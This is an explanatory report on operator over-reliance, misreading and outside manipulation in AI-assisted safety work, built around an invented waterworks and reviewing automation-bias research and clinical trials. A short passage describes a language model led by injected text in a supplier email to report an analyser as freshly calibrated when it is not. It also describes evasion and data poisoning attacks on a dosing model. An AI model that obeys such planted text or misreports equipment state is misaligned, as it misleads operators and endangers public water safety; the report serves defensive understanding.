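# Operator error, misreading and outside manipulation in AI-assisted work: risks and countermeasures

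## How an AI assistant enters safety-relevant work, and three ways it goes wrong

An AI-assisted work system consists of a person, an AI system that advises or acts, and the equipment and procedures around them. A doctor who reads scans with software that marks suspicious spots is part of such a system, and so is a maintenance crew whose schedule depends on a program that predicts when a generator will fail. The operator is the person who uses the AI's output and can accept, change or reject it. The term comes from control rooms, but here it also covers the doctor and the maintenance crew.

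Such a system can become unsafe in three ways: the operator follows wrong advice, the operator misunderstands the output, or an outsider changes what the AI receives or puts out. Testing the AI model alone will not reveal all of these, because accidents can also happen when an operator misunderstands an accurate model or when false readings on the screen mislead a careful operator. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety at the energy company Equinor, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that assessors tend to validate the model and ignore the routines it becomes part of.

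### Grades of assistance

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it.

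An AI that leaves a person in charge can work at four levels. At the lowest, it only shows information, such as a forecast of tomorrow's water demand, and the operator has to work out what follows. At the second, it raises alarms about what deserves attention, and operators will tend to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, whether or not the designers intended this. At the third, it recommends a course of action. *Cognitive Automation*, a policy brief from EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, describes an office example in which software evaluates the state of a project and suggests what to do. At the fourth, it prepares an action and needs only the operator's approval, given with a keypress, to carry it out. At each higher level the operator reasons less and checks more, and checking an answer takes a different skill from producing one.

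Some waterworks no longer rely on operators to approve the AI's decisions. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a plant at Hwaseong in South Korea that runs autonomously, after a pilot completed in April 2022. A conference summary from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in chemical dosing there as "minimal". Busan Metropolitan City also wants autonomous operation, with construction due to start in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029.

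### A waterworks at night

In other cases, a person still makes the decision. *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models in Full Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants* (Martinez, Registe and Rickermann, 2025) reports on 15 models that recommend settings, including those for chlorine-based disinfectant, to operators at eight wastewater and drinking-water plants. All three authors work for Jacobs, the engineering firm that supplies the system.

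The quantity that matters in disinfection is the free chlorine residual, which NSF's *Inexpensive monitoring process powered by machine learning could aid in water treatment* defines as the chlorine that remains after it has oxidised the target contaminants. Operators choose a dose to reach a satisfactory residual, and they often have to estimate how much chlorine the water will need. Simplified, the arithmetic is

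residual = dose − demand,

where demand is the chlorine that the water uses up. If the residual is too low, germs can survive on the way to the tap.

This example uses an invented waterworks that one operator runs at night. The target chlorine residual is 0.5 milligrams per litre. On an ordinary day the chlorine demand is 1.5 milligrams per litre, so the dose is 2.0. Every three hours a predictive model recommends a dose based on chlorine readings from the basins, the current injection rate and the temperature, which are the inputs listed in Shin's (2025) slide presentation on AI-run water plants. The recommendation appears on the human-machine interface (HMI), the screen where the operator monitors and controls the process. The operator accepts or rejects the recommendation and enters the dose. The screen also shows a risk score that the AI computes from the incoming readings.

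### Plant networks and office networks

The pump, the chlorine analysers and the display belong to the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how OT differs from office IT, which manages data. Staff can restart an office server when it hangs, but restarting a plant system may interrupt a process that has to keep running, so engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while plant equipment lasts 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Many plant systems lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and security updates arrive late because both the vendor and the owner must test them first. Isolation once made up for some of these weaknesses, but plants now use the same network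 technology as offices and connect to office networks.

Engineers draw these networks as a stack of layers, the Purdue Model, with sensors at the bottom and business networks at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight partner agencies in December 2025, places AI in the same stack. Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast a number or sort cases into classes, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to prompts, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

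| Level | What sits there | CISA's examples of AI use | In the invented waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for training predictive models | Chlorine analysers, dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies or hold a safe state | Controller that keeps the pump at the set dose |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process, operator displays | Early signs of equipment trouble, alerts to operators | Operator display, server that collects the readings |
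| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Archive of past readings, dosing model |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of plant and office data together | Language model that drafts handover notes |

Most industrial applications still use predictive models, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025). NIST also noted that businesses were adopting generative systems.

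Advice can also cross these layers through the operator, a route the table does not show. Martinez and colleagues send plant data through a one-way link to a cloud platform, where the models run. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, a trade article by two other Jacobs engineers, describes recommendations that arrive on operators' phones. In such an arrangement, the AI needs no connection back to the pump, because the operator can act on its advice. The one-way link makes it hard for an attacker in the cloud to reach the controllers directly, but it does not stop a false recommendation from reaching an operator who is authorized to change the dose.

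### Three bad nights

On the first night, heavy rain washes organic matter into the river. Demand rises to 2.2, so the right dose is 2.7. The model recommends only 1.9, because its training data contain few such storms and the basin readings lag behind the river by two hours. The display also shows that turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, has tripled, but the model does not use that reading. The operator accepts 1.9. The storm water uses up all the chlorine, and water with no residual chlorine flows towards the town for two hours before an analyser detects the drop.

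The second night is dry and the dose is 2.0. Demand has gradually risen to 1.9, which leaves a residual of 0.1, but a film has grown over the outlet analyser's probe and the analyser still reads 0.5. Procedure requires the operator to test the water by hand at two in the morning. The operator sees a low risk score, takes it to mean that the software has checked the probe, and skips the test. But the AI computes the score from the readings, and 0.5 is a normal reading. Nothing in the software examines the probe. The operator's error is a misreading, which means drawing a conclusion that the output does not support.

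On the third night, an intruder who has reached the level 2 server that collects the readings adds 0.4 to every chlorine value. The true residual is 0.5, but the display and the model both receive 0.9. The model recommends cutting the dose from 2.0 to 1.6, which would be correct if the residual were 0.9. The operator checks the advice against the display, finds that they agree, and accepts it. The true residual falls to 0.1, but the display shows the target of 0.5 because the intruder is still adding 0.4.

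For the operator, the second and third nights end the same way, with the screen showing 0.5 when the water contains 0.1. A hand test would reveal the discrepancy on either night. Checking the screen more carefully would not have helped on the third night, because the display and the model get their data from the same server. CISA and its partners list all three dangers: operators who miss what the AI misses, staff who misinterpret outputs, and attackers who manipulate data or models.

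In each case, the operator was supposed to be the safeguard. Ringstad and colleagues criticise this practice of relying on the human overseer as the ultimate barrier and assuming that meaningful oversight is possible. The alternative is an independent safety function, such as a hard limit or automatic shutdown, that works whatever the AI or the operator does. In the invented plant, this could be a valve that closes when a second, separately wired analyser measures too little chlorine, but the plant has no such valve.

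### Terms for errors and attacks

Entering the dose of 1.9 was a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the system advised it. Failing to notice the fouled probe was an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A misreading led to the omission error in this case, but even an operator who knows that the score does not cover the sensor may not check it if no alarm sounds. Two tendencies lead to such errors, and psychologists have competing explanations for them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount contrary information, such as the turbidity reading. Complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less often than its failures warrant.

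Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. If the model had recommended 2.7 on the night of the storm and the operator had rejected it because of a false alarm the week before, that would have been under-reliance, and the water would have been no safer.

Neither can be inferred from how often operators accept recommendations. According to Wastewater Digest, operators at a plant in Pima County, Arizona, follow the chlorine recommendations nearly 100% of the time, while those in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, at first followed advice on another chemical only about 40% of the time. Martinez and colleagues report 54% across all their models. Full acceptance could mean that the model is excellent or that operators have stopped checking. At 40%, operators could be using sound judgement or rejecting good advice. Pima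 County's perfect compliance with its permit is evidence that the model there works well, but it doesn't show what the operators would do with a bad recommendation. The rates themselves are also uncertain. For what looks like the same set of blower recommendations in the Tucson area, the trade article reports 90% acceptance and the conference paper 65%.

An intruder can use evasion, which means altering a trained model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output. In the typical case NIST describes, the altered input stays close to the original but moves the model's prediction to where the attacker wants it. An attacker at the waterworks might shift the temperature and several chlorine readings by amounts too small to notice, in the combination that affects the model's output most. The intruder on the third night used a cruder method, giving the model a false number, which it processed correctly.

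Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model learns something wrong. Suppose the intruder edits the archive in spring to make it look as if past storms needed little chlorine, and the engineers retrain the model on it in summer. In the next storm, the model recommends too little chlorine, even if no intruder is in the network by then.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. The dosing model takes in only numbers, so this attack can't affect it. But if the language model in the office drafts the handover note from emails and maintenance records, an attacker could use a line in a supplier's email to instruct it to report the analyser as freshly calibrated. If it does, the night operator has what looks like a good reason to skip the hand test. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection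 because the attacker plants the instruction in material the model consults instead of typing it in as a user.

### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" to mean the absence of physical harm and "security" to mean the absence of unauthorised access or change. CISA and its partners make the same distinction, and their definition of security also requires that information and systems stay available to the people who need them. The storm and the fouled probe caused safety failures without any security failure. An intruder who only copies the plant's network diagrams causes a security failure that harms nobody, although the diagrams may help with a later attack.

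On the third night, a security failure led to a safety failure. Security failed when the intruder changed the first reading, while the water was still safe. The false reading led the model to make a wrong recommendation, the operator lowered the dose accordingly, and the pump delivered it. Some hours later, poorly disinfected water reached a tap. The intruder didn't need access to the pump. A hand test before the operator accepted the dose could have prevented this, as could a second source of readings for the model or the operator.

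Security measures can also work against safety. Locking an office computer with a password after five idle minutes is good practice, but the same lock on an operator display may take up the minute the operator had to stop a pump. NIST's rule for plants is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

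## Why people rely on wrong advice: theories and the experiments that test them

During the storm, the operator of the invented waterworks accepted a dose of 1.9 even though the tripled turbidity reading was on the screen. Researchers have tried to explain such errors for more than forty years. They disagree about whether operators fail to look at the contrary evidence or look at it and believe the machine anyway. The answer affects how a plant should respond, because a clearer display helps an operator who did not look but does little for one who looked and deferred.

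### Lost practice and impossible monitoring

The oldest of the main explanations comes from *Ironies of Automation*, in which Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators' two remaining jobs are to watch the automation and to take over when it fails.

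Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Someone who used to run the plant by hand and now only watches it may have become a beginner again, and has to take over just when something unusual is going wrong. Such an operator also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this feel. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

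Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a fully attentive operator could not properly check the computer's decisions, because the owners installed it to make better decisions than the operator would. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, as a chlorine dose of 1.9 does on most nights.

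Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and she did not measure how often operators accept bad decisions. Her argument explains why a person may be unable to catch an error, but it is less useful for understanding people who have the evidence in front of them and the skill to read it.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three problems in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is under-reliance, which they traced mostly to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs on one night in 1,000, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off on 2% of healthy nights. It will produce about 20 false alarms for each real one, so an operator who ignores every alarm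 will be right about 95% of the time. The third problem, abuse, is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the people who have to oversee it.

Misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) need opposite remedies, so advice to trust automation less, or more, cannot be right in general. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. On this view, operators' trust should match what the system can and cannot do in the situation at hand.

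Another explanation is divided attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who is also handling a pump repair would therefore check the dosing advice less. Divided attention does not fully explain automation bias, however, because it also occurs in people whose only task is reading heart traces or searching scans for cancer (Lyell and Coiera, 2017, cited in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*).

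### Mental shortcut or too much trust

Jovchevski and colleagues sort the research on automation bias into two accounts. On the mental-shortcut account, people save effort by relying on the machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. Mosier and colleagues defined the bias this way in 1998, after studying pilots, and Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that it does not depend on any belief in the computer's authority. On the over-trust account, people think the machine is more capable than it is. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that, before using either kind of aid, most participants expected an automated one to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the automated aid might err raised participants' trust in it, even though the experimenters had told them that it had made twice as many errors as the participants themselves.

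The accounts lead to different predictions. If people use advice as a shortcut, they should miss more errors when checking or correcting takes more work, accept a colleague's suggestion as readily as a computer's when the work is the same, and act on contrary evidence once they have seen it. If they trust AI too much, labeling a suggestion "AI" should change how they respond to it, people who think well of AI should miss more of its errors, and some people should follow wrong advice even when the contrary evidence is clearly visible.

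Skitka's own results suggest that which account fits depends on the circumstances. In early experiments, where participants could easily see all the relevant data, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The link was weak in the 2000 study. Her group argued that vigilance and effort matter more than beliefs when information is hard to obtain.

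Jovchevski and colleagues keep both accounts and distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting evidence they could easily have checked. In the strong form, they follow it after attending to that evidence. An error counts as either form only if someone with the operator's training could have accessed the evidence with reasonable effort. The waterworks operator who never glanced at the turbidity reading showed weak bias, and one who read it and still accepted 1.9 showed strong bias. On the third night the display agreed with the false advice, so there was no bias unless the hand test counts as accessible evidence.

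Sceptics doubt that the strong form exists. People who follow advice against their own judgement may be unsure of themselves and have good reason to think the AI does better, in which case following it is sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however confident the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, knows that the AI's training data contain too few such people, and adopts the AI's "high risk" label anyway.

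They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices. Among participants who judged the other player very likely to defect, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert made no significant difference. This is good evidence that people will act against their own assessment because of the label. It is harder to establish whether they were wrong to do so. Someone who is right 80% of the time and always defers to an AI that is right 90% of the time will do better overall, but will also repeat all of the AI's mistakes. The loan officer's case is clearer because he knows why the AI is weak on this applicant.

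### When correcting the AI takes effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, which let them control where the errors fell.

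Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. Each participant's first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which contained four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

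Participants who had to type in the right figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong and let more of the AI's errors through, as the shortcut account predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though it did not differ in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent. The extra work apparently made people reluctant to reject any suggestion, right or wrong. In jobs where most suggestions are correct, this reluctance could even raise overall accuracy, but the errors people let through may be the ones that cause harm.

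Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The lack of effect from the early suggestions fits poorly with the idea that people adjust their trust to a system's record. However, three suggestions are a short record, and participants who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to lose trust.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who thought well of AI let more errors through and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. This fits the over-trust account, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect their performance.

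The type of error also made a large difference to how often participants caught it. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of those where the AI had taken a number from the wrong row or column, and 31% of those they could see only if they understood the reporting rules. On one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know those rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Much of the apparent over-reliance or under-reliance here may be a lack of knowledge, which neither account of the bias covers.

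Most participants were not specialists, their mistakes harmed nobody, and the task was short. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could compare ways of reviewing AI output but could not tell whether the suggestions themselves made people perform worse. They also did not label any suggestions as human, so they cannot rule out that people are just as reluctant to correct a colleague when it means extra typing.

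### When the advice carries an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared reliance on an algorithm with reliance on a person. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair grade. Half of the teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, for which the fair grade was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. The others saw only one correct part, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithm had. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

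| Suggested grade | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label, with controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

People kept the harsh grade more often, or changed it less, when it came with the AI label. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% increase in distance, which is the estimate of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The plain averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. They found no significant difference for the lenient grade, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A model of both groups together gives better evidence of the contrast, because it shows a significantly larger effect of the AI label on harsh grades than on lenient ones.

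The checklist was the same under both labels, so a difference in effort cannot easily explain the result. This favours the over-trust account, but not its simplest version, which predicts that teachers would defer to lenient AI grades as well. One of the researchers suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people may take strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this is weak. In the researchers' analysis, perceptions of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. But the teachers answered the questions about ability after they had graded, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague, including in the harsh condition. It is therefore hard to see how its perceived ability could have made them defer to it more. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

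Trust in AI also accounts for only a small part of the error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average, compared with the 3 points they would have been off if they had left the grade unchanged. They may have been influenced by seeing a grade at all, whatever its source, or by their own ideas about what an answer deserves. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that graded without a suggestion. The researchers also didn't record whether teachers read the checklist before deciding, so the results can't show whether the bias was of the weak or the strong kind.

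Teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology showed a clear effect of the label on harsh grades, while older and less confident teachers did not. Monash Business School emphasises these differences, but Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the intervals for some of these groups overlap. The task was also unusually easy because a checklist revealed the answer. In ordinary marking, uncertainty and fatigue could make teachers defer more, or rely more on their own judgement. Trials with clinicians, pilots and other professionals test decisions closer to those that can injure people.

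### How researchers measure reliance

The two experiments used different measures. Beck and colleagues counted accepted errors and rejected correct answers separately, while Goulas and colleagues measured a distance in points. Other researchers ask people how much they trust a system, but trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. An operator may follow a system he distrusts because the procedure requires it.

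In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. They searched for experiments since 2018 that measured this with objective data, excluded those that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, and kept 22 studies out of 729 search results. Twenty of these used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most had participants work in steps, typically giving their own answer before seeing the advice. This shows who abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, but it may also make people think harder than they would at work, where the recommendation is often on the screen from the start.

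Two rates capture most of what matters about reliance on AI advice: the share of correct recommendations that people follow (c) and the share of wrong ones they follow (w). Under-reliance is 1 − c and over-reliance is w. Acceptance rates like those from Pima County and Woonsocket combine c and w. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an acceptance rate of 91.5% could come from operators who follow 95% of the good advice and 60% of the bad, or from operators who accept 91.5% of everything and cannot tell good advice from bad. To measure c and w separately, someone has to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

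### The accuracy of a person with an AI

We can use these rates to work out when advice helps. Suppose the operator must choose among several actions, only one of which is right. The AI recommends the right one with probability a. An operator who sets the advice aside decides alone and is right with probability h.

If the advice is right, the operator follows it with probability c and is right. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c, the operator decides alone and is right with probability h. The chance of a right decision is therefore c + (1 − c)h. If the advice is wrong, the operator can be right only by not following it and then finding the right action alone, which has a probability of (1 − w)h. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the accuracy of the person and the AI together:

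T = a[c + (1 − c)h] + (1 − a)(1 − w)h

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and an operator who is right 80% of the time alone follows 95% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice, their joint accuracy is T = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.32, or about 0.92. This is higher than the operator's accuracy alone (0.80) and slightly higher than the AI's (0.90).

Now suppose a fault or an attack reduces the AI's accuracy to 0.5 and the operator goes on as before. T drops to about 0.66, and the operator would do better with the AI switched off. Subtracting h from T shows where the balance lies:

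T − h = ac(1 − h) − (1 − a)wh

The first term is the gain from correct advice when the operator alone would have been wrong, and the second is the loss from wrong advice when the operator alone would have been right. The two terms are equal when a is about 0.72. A more skilled operator has less to gain and more to lose, so the AI must be more accurate when h is higher.

The formula needs at least three possible actions, because with only two, an operator who rejects wrong advice is left with the right answer and needs no further skill to find it. The formula also counts every error the same, although a slightly high dose and a missed dose have very different consequences.

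Its main assumption is that h, c and w stay fixed, and there are reasons to doubt all three. Bainbridge's argument implies that h declines as operators lose practice. It may also decline within a single task. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, although overall they gave AI predictions too little weight. The rate w depends on the kind of error. Beck's participants accepted 18% of the typing mistakes and 69% of the errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot.

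The formula also holds only if the operator is as good on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest. Difficult cases are often difficult for both, and an intruder who feeds the same false readings to the model and the display impairs the operator's judgement as well as the advice. If h is only 0.4 in the cases where the AI is wrong, T at an accuracy of 0.5 is about 0.58 instead of 0.66. People seem to overlook this dependence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as if they were independent.

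### When errors become rare

A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but people may act on a larger share of them. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring automation effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Checking also finds errors less often, which gives a busy operator good reason to check less. If each check takes five minutes, an operator spends 50 minutes per error found when one recommendation in ten is wrong, and more than eight hours when one in a hundred is. The errors that engineers have not yet removed may also be the ones that look most plausible.

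The table shows what this could mean if c stays at 0.95, h stays at 0.8, and w rises from 0.6 to 0.95 as the AI improves. The values of w are illustrative.

| | AI accuracy (a) | Share of wrong advice followed (w) | Person with AI (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, normal operation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Original AI, fault or attack | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Improved AI, normal operation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
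| Improved AI, fault or attack | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The improved AI performs better on every normal day but worse on the bad day. With w at 0.95, the operator provides little protection against the AI's errors, and the AI must be right 80% of the time, up from 72%, for its advice to do more good than harm.

How quickly and how far w rises is unknown. Beck and colleagues saw no change after three correct suggestions, but an operator may see thousands before the first serious error. Operators may become more careful again once they notice the advice has gone bad, so the low figures apply to the period before they notice. On the third night at the waterworks, that period could be long because the intruder's false readings also hid the effects of the wrong dose.

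## Experiments with clinicians, plant operators and officers given wrong AI advice

The volunteers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues had little reason to care whether the figures were right. Doctors, plant operators and soldiers have more training to help them judge advice, and their mistakes can injure people. Some experiments suggest that such professionals follow wrong AI advice much less often than crowd workers do, but other experiments show that it can strongly affect them too.

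### Planting errors in the advice

Researchers choose cases with an established answer and replace some of the AI's correct recommendations with wrong ones, so they know in advance which recommendations are wrong. They then see how people decide.

The measured harm from wrong AI advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors find the right diagnosis in 75% of cases without advice, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 points compared with no advice and by 30 points compared with correct advice, but half of that 30-point gap is the benefit correct advice would have brought. An experiment without a no-advice group can measure only the 30-point gap.

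Some experiments compare separate groups, while others record each person's own answer before showing the advice. Someone who has already given an answer may be less swayed by the advice than someone who sees it from the start.

### Physicians and a chatbot with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically, so they knew that a chatbot can be wrong.

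Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other 22 to receive the model's unmodified recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the reasoning on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded how often the first-choice diagnosis was correct.

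| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The unadjusted differences are smaller than the adjusted ones, at 11.6 points for the reasoning score and 14.4 for the first-choice diagnosis. Both sets of figures cover all six cases, including the three on which the second group also received good advice. If that group did as well as the other on those three, its physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, instead of 90.5%. On this rough estimate, they made almost four times as many wrong diagnoses when the advice was wrong.

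Some participants may never have seen the errors, since about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The effect on those who did was probably larger than the average suggests. The trial cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone had taken it, but it does show that such a course is not enough to make wrong advice harmless. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether warning signals reduce the effect of wrong advice.

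### Would any false information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any false information would have this effect. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note may also be misled, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial aimed to measure automation bias, according to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). To show that the technology matters, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same wrong suggestions from a source other than a machine.

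To separate the effect of the false information from that of the ChatGPT label, a control group would have to read the same text, with the same errors, under a human consultant's name. If physicians made as many mistakes in both groups, the false information would be the cause, but any extra mistakes under ChatGPT's name would be due to the label. Getting the advice would have to take equal effort in both groups, since people may also use a chatbot's answer because it is quicker to get.

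A group without any advice would show how much harm the errors did. As in the previous section, a physician who receives wrong advice is right with probability (1 − w)h, where h is the accuracy without advice and w is the share of wrong advice the physician follows. The trial estimates this product at about 0.62 but does not measure w or h separately. If these physicians would have been right 90% of the time alone, they followed about 31% of the wrong advice. If they would have been right 75% of the time, they followed about 18%. If they would have been right 62% of the time, they followed none of it, and the entire gap between the groups arose because correct advice helped the control group.

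An earlier trial that included a group without AI makes this last possibility seem unlikely. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. If access to a good model helps physicians so little, the missing help cannot explain much of a 14-point gap. However, the two trials are only loosely comparable, because they used different physicians and cases, and Qazi's control group had error-free recommendations prepared for it.

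Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats a trial without the comparison its conclusion needs as a "signal", a reason to investigate further. That label fits the claim that physicians defer to advice because it comes from a machine. A randomised comparison directly supports the narrower claim that trained physicians diagnose worse when half of a chatbot's recommendations are wrong than when all are right. A hospital first needs to know whether a faulty chatbot endangers patients. Why physicians follow the wrong advice matters when the hospital chooses a remedy, because teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will do little if they would have believed the same text from anyone.

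### Pathologists and a model's own mistakes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied pathologists without planting errors in the AI advice. They asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

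The specialists first judged the images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with an AI that displayed its own estimate and marked the cells it had detected. In each round they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a working model that the researchers had trained on one set of breast cancer images and also applied to images from two other sets. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest.

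Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. They then counted how often wrong advice turned a correct estimate into an incorrect one. If the true value was 30%, for example, they would count a specialist who estimated 35% without the AI, then changed to 20% after seeing its estimate of 15%.

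The specialists made 560 judgements with the AI. In 67 of them, they moved to the other side of the 25% line to agree with it. Of these changes, 29 corrected an earlier mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 were about 7% of all the judgements made with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

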